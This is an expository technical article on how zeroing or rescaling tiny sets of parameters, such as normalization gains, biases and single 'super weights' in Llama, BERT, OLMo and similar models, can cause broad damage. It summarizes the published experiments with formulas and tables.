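# How changing very few parameters can still cause broad model damage

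## Parameters, activations and what counts as damage

A large language model computes its text from billions of stored numbers, called parameters. In some models, changing a tiny share of them spoils the output on every input. Llama-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has about 6.7 billion parameters. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just one of them to zero made the model write gibberish.

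A model's parameters are the stored numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every prompt. An activation is a number the model computes from its parameters and one particular input, and it lasts only for that computation. Overwriting an activation therefore disturbs one run of the model, while overwriting a parameter disturbs every run that uses it. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, nearly every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). The main exception is the input embedding table, where each token uses only its own row.

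That still leaves most parameters harmless to change. Which ones are not depends on their place in the computation.

### One token's path through the model

The formulas here describe the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. They follow *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), with small changes in notation.

The model first looks up the token in the embedding table and copies out its row, a vector $h_1$ of $d$ numbers. In Llama-2-7B, the second version of the model, $d$ is 4,096. Each of the $d$ positions is a channel. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector to which every later block adds its output:

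$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

The blocks $F_i$ alternate between attention and feed-forward, and one of each makes a layer. "Pre-norm" means the model normalizes each block's input but not the stream itself. Because the stream is a plain sum, anything a block writes stays there unless a later block writes its negative. A bad value written in layer 2 can therefore still be present in layer 20. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes this persistence central to its account of transformers.

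Two kinds of normalization are common:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j-\mu}{\sigma} + b_j$$

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the channels, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each channel by a learned gain $g_j$ and adds a learned bias $b_j$. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction to save computation. The gains start at 1 and change during training. GPT-2 has LayerNorm and biases in all its layers, while Llama has RMSNorm and no biases. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) uses this contrast to define its two test architectures.

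RMSNorm divides every channel of $h$ by the same number, so enlarging one channel shrinks the others in the output. Doubling every channel leaves the output unchanged. If 4,096 channels all equal 1, the divisor is also 1. Raising one of them to 1,000 increases the divisor to about 15.7, which shrinks each of the other 4,095 channels to about a sixteenth of its former size.

In the attention block, tokens exchange information. Write $\hat h_t$ for the normalized vector of the token at position $t$. Each attention head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and then averages the values of the current and earlier tokens:

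$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a head's query vector, 128 in Llama-2-7B. The weights $a_{ts}$ add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and this rotation has no learned parameters. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, combines the outputs of all heads and writes the result into the residual stream.

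The feed-forward block works on each token separately:

$$F(\hat h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\hat h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\hat h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In Llama-2-7B, the gate and up matrices each expand 4,096 channels into 11,008 hidden units, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ brings them back to 4,096 channels. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ sets how much of hidden unit $k$ is added to channel $j$ of the stream, for every token. When the gate and up branches are both large, their product grows roughly with the square of the input.

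After the last layer the model normalizes once more and scores the vocabulary:

$$z = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Row $v$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output row of token $v$. Its dot product with the final vector is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax on the right turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

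### Where the parameters sit

The configuration file for Llama-2-7B on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists 32 layers, 11,008 hidden units, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. It also specifies no biases and separate matrices for input embedding and output. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes one gain vector before every attention block, one before every feed-forward block and one before the output layer, so the model has 65. These dimensions give the following parameter counts.

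| Part of Llama-2-7B | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole model | 6,738,415,616 | 100% |
| All feed-forward matrices | 4,328,521,728 | 64.2% |
| All attention matrices | 2,147,483,648 | 31.9% |
| Input embedding | 131,072,000 | 1.9% |
| Output layer | 131,072,000 | 1.9% |
| One down-projection | 45,088,768 | 0.67% |
| All normalization gains | 266,240 | 0.004% |
| One embedding row, output row or gain vector | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
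| One weight | 1 | 0.000000015% |

The update fraction is the share of stored parameters whose values a change alters. The right-hand column gives this fraction for changing each part alone. An embedding row and a gain vector have the same update fraction, but the row acts only where its token occurs in the input, while the gain vector acts on every token.

### Measuring how far the output moves

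Functional change needs its own measure, independent of what happened to the parameters. Run the original and the altered model over the same text, so that at each position $t$ both see the same preceding tokens, and compare their next-token distributions $p_t$ and $q_t$. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and large when the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that the original favoured. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

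A value of $D$ is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most probable token changed. For small changes, this flip rate grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. If a disturbance shifts the logits by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, but KL changes in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. A hundredfold drop in KL therefore means only about a tenfold drop in changed tokens. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts, so KL values from different texts do not compare well.

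Total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, generalizes better. In Felicio's data, the flip rate was a median 1.05 times the total variation. But the perturbations were mostly spread over whole matrices (rounding, pruning, random noise, removal of layers), and none changed only one weight or one gain vector, so it is unknown whether the ratio holds for such edits.

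Perplexity is the older and more common measure. It compares a model with real text instead of with its former self:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(x_t)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually occurs. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Zeroing the one weight in Llama-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211, a rise in average loss of about 5.4 nats per token. For comparison, the median KL divergence in Felicio's tests of 4-bit rounding, a change to nearly all the weights, was 0.108 nats. The two figures are not strictly the same quantity (they would be if the original model's probabilities matched the text perfectly), but a gap that wide survives the difference.

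Perplexity can hide damage because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. Accuracy on a set of questions can hide it in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes, which store weights or activations in fewer bits, on seven tasks. Accuracy moved by no more than two percent, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly cancelled because models tend to choose wrong answers by a smaller margin, so those answers change more easily. On one exam-style test, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, some of which became correct.

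Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay well above chance in a badly damaged model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few critical weights in OLMo-7B, an open research model. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on easy four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing gives about 25%. The test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to four supplied answers, and a model can still rank these tolerably well after losing the ability to write an answer itself.

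### Kinds of damage and kinds of change

*Collapse* is damage so broad that text becomes incoherent, perplexity rises by orders of magnitude, or accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Any one of these is enough, so OLMo-7B counts as collapsed because of its perplexity, even though its accuracy did not fall that far.

Other damage removes *some abilities* and leaves the rest intact, as when a model writes normally but can no longer do arithmetic. An average over many tasks can miss such a loss entirely. The affected abilities are seldom cleanly separated from the rest. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work on groups of neurons that each carry knowledge of one type of relation, where switching off one group could also affect knowledge of other relations.

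A model can also undergo *a broad shift in behaviour* while its text stays fluent. For example, it might refuse harmless requests or agree with whatever the user claims. Its perplexity on Wikipedia may barely change. Not every such shift is damage. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made Llama 2-Chat by training Llama 2 further to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. The chat model would have been a failure if it had behaved exactly like its base model. Functional change measures how much behaviour has changed, but not whether it has improved. Dutta and colleagues could treat any difference as a fault because a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, but after training somebody has to judge whether the new behaviour is worse.

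What happens to the parameter also varies, and results for one kind of change do not carry over to another:

- Zeroing replaces a value $w$ with 0. Papers also call it pruning, masking or disabling. It shows whether the model depends on the value as it stands.
- Rescaling replaces $w$ with $cw$. Yu and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 3 on critical weights, and some factors above 1 slightly improved accuracy, so a weight can be fatal to remove and harmless to enlarge.
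- Corruption puts a wrong number in storage. Rounding usually makes a small error. A single wrong bit can make a huge one: in the 16-bit format float16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 1,311.
- Training moves values along the gradient of a loss, over many steps and usually many parameters at once. The new values depend on the data and the step size, and nothing guarantees that weights which are dangerous to zero are good ones to train.

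### Trained numbers and altered entries

With training, "few parameters" can mean two different things. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learn a low-rank update to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

Training adjusts only $r(d+k)$ numbers, but the product $BA$ has $dk$ entries, which are generally all nonzero. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, width 12,288 and 96 layers, using rank $r=4$ on the query and value matrices means training about 19 million numbers, or 0.01% of the model. Adding the update to the stored matrices changes about 29 billion entries, so the update fraction is then roughly 17%.

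Reinforcement learning can produce updates that are sparse but close to full rank, unlike LoRA's, which are dense and low-rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left all but 5–30% of the weights effectively unchanged, although all of them were trainable. The changes to almost every matrix were nearly full-rank, which means that no small set of vectors could generate them.

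Even without training, the number of changed parameters depends on how the software stores the model. Every normalization in Llama feeds directly into one or more weight matrices, so one can multiply its gains into those matrices and set the gains to 1 without changing the model's function. Changing one gain before a feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B is therefore equivalent to rescaling one column in each of two matrices, or 22,016 entries. Changing all 266,240 gains, 0.004% of the parameters, is equivalent to rescaling 4.6 billion matrix entries, or 69% of the model.

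## Normalization gains and biases

### One gain, thousands of weights

Folding Llama's gains into the matrices that follow them takes one line of algebra. Let $n$ be the vector after the division by its root mean square but before the gains act, so that $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g\odot n$. For any matrix $W$ that takes this vector as input,

$$W(g\odot n) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n = W'n, \qquad W'_{ij} = W_{ij}\,g_j$$

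where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Column $j$ of $W'$ is column $j$ of $W$ times $g_j$. Multiplying one gain by $c$ therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying column $j$ by $c$ in every matrix that receives the normalized vector.

In Llama-2-7B, scaling one gain before a feed-forward block has the same effect as scaling 22,016 weights. For a gain before an attention block, the number is 12,288, because the query, key and value matrices have 4,096 rows each. For a gain before the output layer, it is 32,000, one per vocabulary token. These numbers depend on the architecture. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama-3-8B as having 14,336 hidden units, a vocabulary of 128,256, and eight key and value heads for 32 query heads. In that model, the counts are 28,672 for a gain before a feed-forward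 block, 6,144 before an attention block and 128,256 before the output layer.

Some gains have no matrix directly after them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that Gemma 3, an open Google model, also normalizes its queries, its keys and the output of each block. The gains on a block's output go straight into the residual stream, so folding does not work for them. They also widen the range of functions the model can compute, while gains in front of a matrix add nothing the matrix could not do by itself.

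Even rescaling all 32,000 weights in channel $j$'s output column changes almost nothing if the channel stays close to zero for every token.

### The final gains and the temperature

One change to the gains has an effect that algebra alone can predict. Multiply every gain of the final normalization by $c$, and every logit becomes $c$ times as large:

$$z' = W_{\text{out}}(c\,g\odot n) = c\,z, \qquad p'(v) = \frac{e^{c z_v}}{\sum_u e^{c z_u}}$$

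Text-generation software has a setting with the same effect, the temperature $T$, by which it divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Multiplying the final gains by $c$ divides the temperature by $c$, at every prediction the model makes. (In a model with a bias in its final normalization, the bias needs the same factor.) For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

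| Factor $c$ | First token | Second token | Third token | Loss if the second token is right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 10.00 |

As long as $c$ is positive, the ranking of tokens by probability never changes, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write the same text as before, however bad its perplexity becomes. With $c$ near zero, Llama-2-7B would give all 32,000 tokens nearly the same probability, for a perplexity of about 32,000. That counts as collapse, and text sampled from those probabilities would be noise. The change affects 4,096 parameters, 0.00006% of the model.

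Some neurons in trained models have a similar effect on individual predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write mostly in directions the output layer barely uses. Their output changes the size of the residual vector and therefore the divisor in the final LayerNorm, which rescales all the logits together. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports zeroing three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This changed the spread of the predicted probabilities far more than the loss, and it hardly changed the choice of token.

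### What a bias does, and why placement matters

Folding carries LayerNorm's bias along too. With $b_{\text{in}}$ for the bias of the following linear layer, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a formula equivalent to

$$W(g\odot n + b) + b_{\text{in}} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n + (Wb + b_{\text{in}})$$

The bracket does not contain $n$, so it is the same vector for every token of every text. Adding $\delta$ to $b_j$ therefore shifts the result by $\delta$ times column $j$ of $W$ for every input. In the final normalization, this shift raises some tokens' logits relative to others by a fixed amount. For example, raising one token's logit by 0.7 roughly doubles its odds against any token whose logit does not change. Zeroing a channel's gain still leaves the constant $b_j$, so removing the channel from the normalization's output requires zeroing the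 bias as well.

How far such a change reaches depends on where the normalization sits. Unlike the pre-norm Llama, the original transformer of 2017 and BERT, Google's 2018 model for text understanding, are post-norm. They normalize the sum itself:

$$h_{i+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big)$$

In a post-norm model, zeroing $g_j$ and $b_j$ erases channel $j$ from the residual stream at that point. Both the next block and the skip connection around it receive zero in that channel. Later blocks can write new values into the channel, but its old contents are lost. In a pre-norm model, the same change zeroes the channel only in one block's input. The residual stream keeps its value $h_j$, so later layers are affected only through the change in that block's output.

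Post-norm gains also compound. If one channel has a gain of 1.2 in twelve successive normalizations and the others have a gain of 1, that channel grows about ninefold relative to the others, ignoring mean subtraction and whatever the blocks add.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Before current models adopted RMSNorm, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) showed in *BERT Busters* how much a post-norm model can depend on a few normalization gains and biases. They worked mainly with six models of the BERT family, which fill in masked words rather than write text from left to right. Each layer of these models ends with a LayerNorm. They called a channel an outlier dimension if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean gain and mean bias of that layer's final LayerNorm. They lowered the threshold to two standard deviations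 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and required only a third of the layers for BERT-large.

BERT-base has 768 channels, and the search found two outliers, 308 and 381. Channel 308 has an unusually large gain in layer 9 (1.62, compared with an average of 0.83) and an unusually small one in layer 3 (0.41, compared with an average of 0.85). Channel 381 has an unusually small gain in all twelve layers, and in layer 11 it has both a gain of 0.19 and the layer's largest bias, 1.23. The outliers' positions seem to arise by chance during training, since two published copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different channels.

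Kovaleva and colleagues then zeroed the gain and bias of an outlier channel in the last LayerNorm of every layer, which changes 24 parameters per channel in a 12-layer model. They measured the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text and compared it with the loss after zeroing ordinary channels in the same way. For one outlier, the control is the average over all ordinary channels, zeroed one at a time. For the full set of outliers, it is the average over 1,000 random draws of equally many ordinary channels.

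| Model | Unchanged | One ordinary channel | Worst outlier (parameters zeroed) | Random set | All outliers (parameters zeroed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 (8) | 2.28 | 2.93 (16) |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 (16) | 2.04 | 3.21 (32) |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 (24) | 2.31 | 4.53 (48) |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 (48) | 2.29 | 5.49 (144) |
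| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 (24) | 1.96 | 6.92 (72) |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 (24) | 2.00 | 7.85 (48) |

RoBERTa degraded most. Its exponentiated loss, calculated as for perplexity, rose from about 7 in the intact model to 187 with one outlier zeroed and 2,570 with both. The collapse was visible in its output. In a sentence about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact model filled in a masked word to give "comedy, action, and horror", while the damaged model gave "comedy, dinner, and horror". The damaged model also replaced unmasked words. Zeroing two ordinary channels instead left the same sentence almost unchanged.

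Removing both of BERT-base's outlier channels does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Removing channel 308 raises the loss by about 1.0 and removing channel 381 raises it by about 0.1, but removing both raises it by 2.2. One channel may partly compensate when the other is removed, though the experiment does not test that directly.

Size alone was a poor guide to which parameters matter. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base, together with their biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases with their gains raised it to 3.42, and zeroing the two outliers raised it to 4.53, although all three changes involve 48 parameters. An outlier's parameters sit in the same channel in layer after layer, which seems to be part of why they are critical. Zeroing the two outliers in only the first layer, or only the last, had little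 effect. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and it rose further as earlier layers were included.

In preliminary tests, the same team zeroed entire rows of the weight matrices in BERT's embedding and linear layers at the outlier positions and saw no significant change, even though those rows hold far more parameters than the normalization gains and biases do.

For the practical tasks, they fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of tests of sentence understanding, and then zeroed the two outlier channels. The score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, from 88.8 to 44.7. Scores fell by 32.3 points for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, by about 28 for recognizing whether one sentence implies another (on the largest such test), and by 20.8 for judging sentiment. Scores on the other four tasks fell by between 8.6 and 13.0 points.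 Zeroing random pairs of ordinary channels lowered scores by at most 1.1 points.

The two outliers also served different tasks. Zeroing channel 308 alone cost 23.4 points on sentence similarity and 2.2 on grammar, whereas zeroing channel 381 alone cost 4.4 and 22.2. Most of the damaged models still scored above guessing. Sentiment accuracy, for instance, ended at 71.7%, where guessing gives about half. (Zeroing the outliers before fine-tuning did far less harm, because the fine-tuning could make up for them.)

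Kovaleva and colleagues found similar channels in three other post-norm models. In GPT-2 large, which is pre-norm, they zeroed the weights that write to a channel at the end of every feed-forward block, instead of changing the gains. Doing this for one channel, which meant zeroing about 185,000 weights, raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Doing it for six channels raised perplexity more than 300-fold. This shows that pre-norm models can have critical channels too, but not whether their gains are as fragile as BERT's.

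### Models that never had gains

From these results one might conclude that gains and biases do something a transformer cannot do without. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, had already found otherwise. They trained networks on eight datasets, with the usual LayerNorm and with a version that had no gains or biases. The simpler version did better on four datasets and equally well on two:

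| Dataset | With gains and biases | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| English–Vietnamese translation (BLEU) | 31.2 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Film reviews, two classes (accuracy, %) | 77.21 | 76.66 |
| Film reviews, five classes (accuracy, %) | 39.23 | 40.54 |
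| Handwritten digits (accuracy, %) | 99.13 | 99.09 |
| Sentence parsing (score, %) | 89.12 | 89.19 |

BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. On the Vietnamese and Wikipedia data, the networks with gains and biases fitted their training data better but did worse on new data, so Xu and colleagues blamed overfitting.

The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues asked whether training can succeed without these parameters, while Kovaleva and colleagues asked what happens when they are removed from a trained model, whose other weights have adapted to them. A model that could have been trained without these parameters can still come to depend on them if it is trained with them. Folding the gains into the weights that follow them can even turn any trained pre-norm model into an equivalent model without gains.

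Newer evidence suggests that gains help training slightly. Wang and colleagues trained Llama models of 120 million parameters. Without gains, the final loss was 0.028 higher (about 3% more perplexity), or 0.015 higher after they tuned the learning rate separately. Overfitting matters less here than in the 2019 experiments, because their models generally saw about 100 tokens of text per parameter. Removing 48 of RoBERTa's gains and biases after training raised its loss by 5.86, which is more than a hundred times as much, though the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

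Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model: a single matrix that gradient descent, in infinitely small steps, pulls towards a target matrix. Let $w_j$ be column $j$, $w^*_j$ its target and $a_j = g_j w_j$ the column after folding. Without gains, the column moves at the speed $w^*_j - w_j$. With gains, it moves at

$$\dot a_j = \big(g_j^2 I + w_j w_j^\top\big)\,(w^*_j - a_j)$$

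If training starts from $g_j = 1$ and $w_j = 0$, then $g_j^2 - \lVert w_j\rVert^2$ stays at 1. The factor in the first bracket is therefore never below 1, and it grows with the column, which speeds up learning. The columns with the largest targets therefore end up with the largest gains, which would help explain why an unusual gain can mark an important channel. But real networks are far more complicated, and BERT's channel 381 does not fit the pattern because its gains are small.

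*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that several recent language model suites use normalization without gains, and it reports a possible drawback. A 162-million-parameter model without gains had sudden jumps in its loss during training, while the same model with gains, started from the same random seed, had none. Models with gains could still develop slower instabilities.

### Changed gains in recent models

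The closest modern counterpart to the BERT experiments comes from Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*. They took Llama-3.2-3B, a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, and looked for gains far from the average. Instead of zeroing these, they set them to the mean, a milder change that leaves every channel in use. They treated outlying channels in the attention and feed-forward matrices in the same way, and repeated each test on equally many random channels. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 7.83 and rose as the threshold for an outlier came down:

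| What they set to the mean | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outlying gains | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| Random gains | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |
| Outlying query, key and value channels | 7.84 | 7.92 | 10.97 |
| Random query, key and value channels | 7.83 | 7.84 | 14.04 |
| Outlying feed-forward channels | 7.83 | 7.91 | 15.38 |
| Random feed-forward channels | 7.83 | 7.85 | 9.50 |

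Changing the outlying gains did the most damage at every threshold, even though each gain is a single number and a channel of a matrix contains thousands. All the gains in front of the model's attention and feed-forward blocks make up about 0.005% of its parameters, and only some of them were changed. Perplexity rose eightfold only when every gain beyond two standard deviations was changed. Changing just the few most extreme gains raised it by less than 7%. This is far less damage than RoBERTa's collapse, but the change was also milder, so it is unclear from this comparison whether pre-norm models are more robust.

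Macocco and colleagues studied the vector that enters the output layer in eight models. They set to zero the channels that had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. This is equivalent to zeroing each channel's gain in the final normalization, along with its bias if it has one. They tested the models on predicting the next token in 50,000 Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Channels zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
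|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. For Llama-3-8B, the twelve gains amount to 0.00000015% of the parameters. The model is damaged but does not collapse, which makes sense because the change comes so late in the model that no later layer can amplify it.

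In most of these models, the channels work much like a bias. They raise the scores of common tokens such as "the" and "in" regardless of context, and the remaining channels have to outweigh them when a rarer word should come next. Removing these channels from Llama-3-8B increased the number of different tokens it chose over the test from 8,034 to 12,030. In OPT-13B, the channels are even more extreme than in the other models, but their contributions to the scores nearly cancel, and removing them had almost no effect.

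A channel with a large gain can be unnecessary for some tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the first token of a text carries a massive activation, which a few large gains in one layer help to create. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) zeroed the channels with the largest gains in that token's attention input, from that layer on, without changing the gains themselves. Removing 10% of the channels raised the average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, and removing 70% left it at 64.6. The score dropped sharply, to 37.9, only when all the channels were removed. Masking random channels of the same token did much more harm than masking those with the largest gains, and lowered accuracy on a test of physical common sense from 80.3% to 56.0%. Zeroing the gains themselves would have affected every token, so this result does not show that Qwen3-4B can work without them.

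Random hardware faults rarely hit a critical channel. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes 5,000 simulated processor errors in each of several models, including members of the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Normalization was the least vulnerable component, with a score generally below 0.02. Attention and feed-forward blocks scored 0.03 to 0.06, and the output layer scored higher. These faults disrupt a computation only temporarily, whereas an incorrect stored gain would affect every token.

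## Single weights whose change makes a model collapse

OLMo's normalization layers have no gains or biases to zero or rescale, but zeroing two weights elsewhere in the 1.28-billion-parameter OLMo-1B raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to nearly 48,000. Yu and colleagues call a single weight a super weight if zeroing it makes the model collapse. In 2024 they listed 21 super weights in nine open models, all in down-projections.

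### Finding a super weight

Llama-7B has far too many weights to zero them one by one and retest the model each time. Yu and colleagues found a shortcut in the arithmetic of the down-projection. For a single token, let $x_k$ be hidden unit $k$ and $y_j$ the number that the matrix adds to channel $j$ of the residual stream:

$$y_j=\sum_{k} W_{jk}\,x_k$$

In Llama-7B this sum has 11,008 terms, and normally no single term matters much. But if an extremely large hidden activation $x_k$ is multiplied by a large weight $W_{jk}$, their product dominates the sum, so that $y_j \approx W_{jk}x_k$. The position of the extreme input then gives the weight's column $k$, and the position of the extreme output gives its row $j$, which together identify the weight.

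The search needs only one prompt. Yu and colleagues ran the model once and recorded the largest input and the largest output of every layer's down-projection. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2 (counting from 0), the input at hidden unit 7,003 and the output at channel 3,968, so the candidate is the weight in row 3,968 and column 7,003. They then zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared.

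### What one weight does in Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues also zeroed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some larger than the super weight, to test whether zeroing any large weight would do as much damage. The last column below gives the score expected from guessing.

| Test of Llama-7B | Intact | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 others zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard science questions (%) | 41.8 | 19.8 | 41.5 | 25 |
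| Easy science questions (%) | 75.3 | 39.6 | 74.8 | 25 |
| Science exam questions (%) | 94.6 | 39.4 | 94.4 | 25 |
| Choosing how a passage goes on (%) | 56.9 | 30.7 | 56.4 | 25 |
| Physical common sense (%) | 78.7 | 59.9 | 78.5 | 50 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (%) | 70.0 | 56.1 | 69.1 | 50 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (%) | 73.5 | 0.5 | 69.9 | 0 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 | 29 |
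| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 | |
| Perplexity, web text | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 | |

Removing the super weight lowered average accuracy by 35 points, while removing the 7,000 others lowered it by less than one. The damaged model still scores above chance on five of the six multiple-choice tests, so Yu and colleagues' description of it as guessing is slightly too strong. The collapse is clearest on the test without answer options. Part of the damage comes from losing a massive activation that the weight creates, but restoring that activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

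Without the weight, probability moves from meaningful words to stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Over 500 prompts, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of the full stop rose about fivefold and that of the comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's first choice is "the", at only 9.0%. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B shift in the same direction. (Zeroing the extreme channels just before Llama-3-8B's output layer had the opposite effect and made its choice of words more varied.)

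Enlarging a super weight is a different matter. Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of four models by factors from 0 to 3 and reported the factor that gave the best average accuracy:

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy at the best factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 70.51% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.49% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 75.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% |

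Each scaling factor was chosen using the same tests that measured the gains, so part of these tiny gains may be luck. The gain was bigger in a 4-bit version of Llama-7B whose weights were rounded in large blocks, from 66.2% to 67.5%, perhaps because enlarging the single weight offsets some of the rounding error.

### How many there are, and where

Yu and colleagues published the position of every super weight they found.

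| Model | Super weights | Layers, counting from 0 | Channels they write to |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3, 3, 10 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
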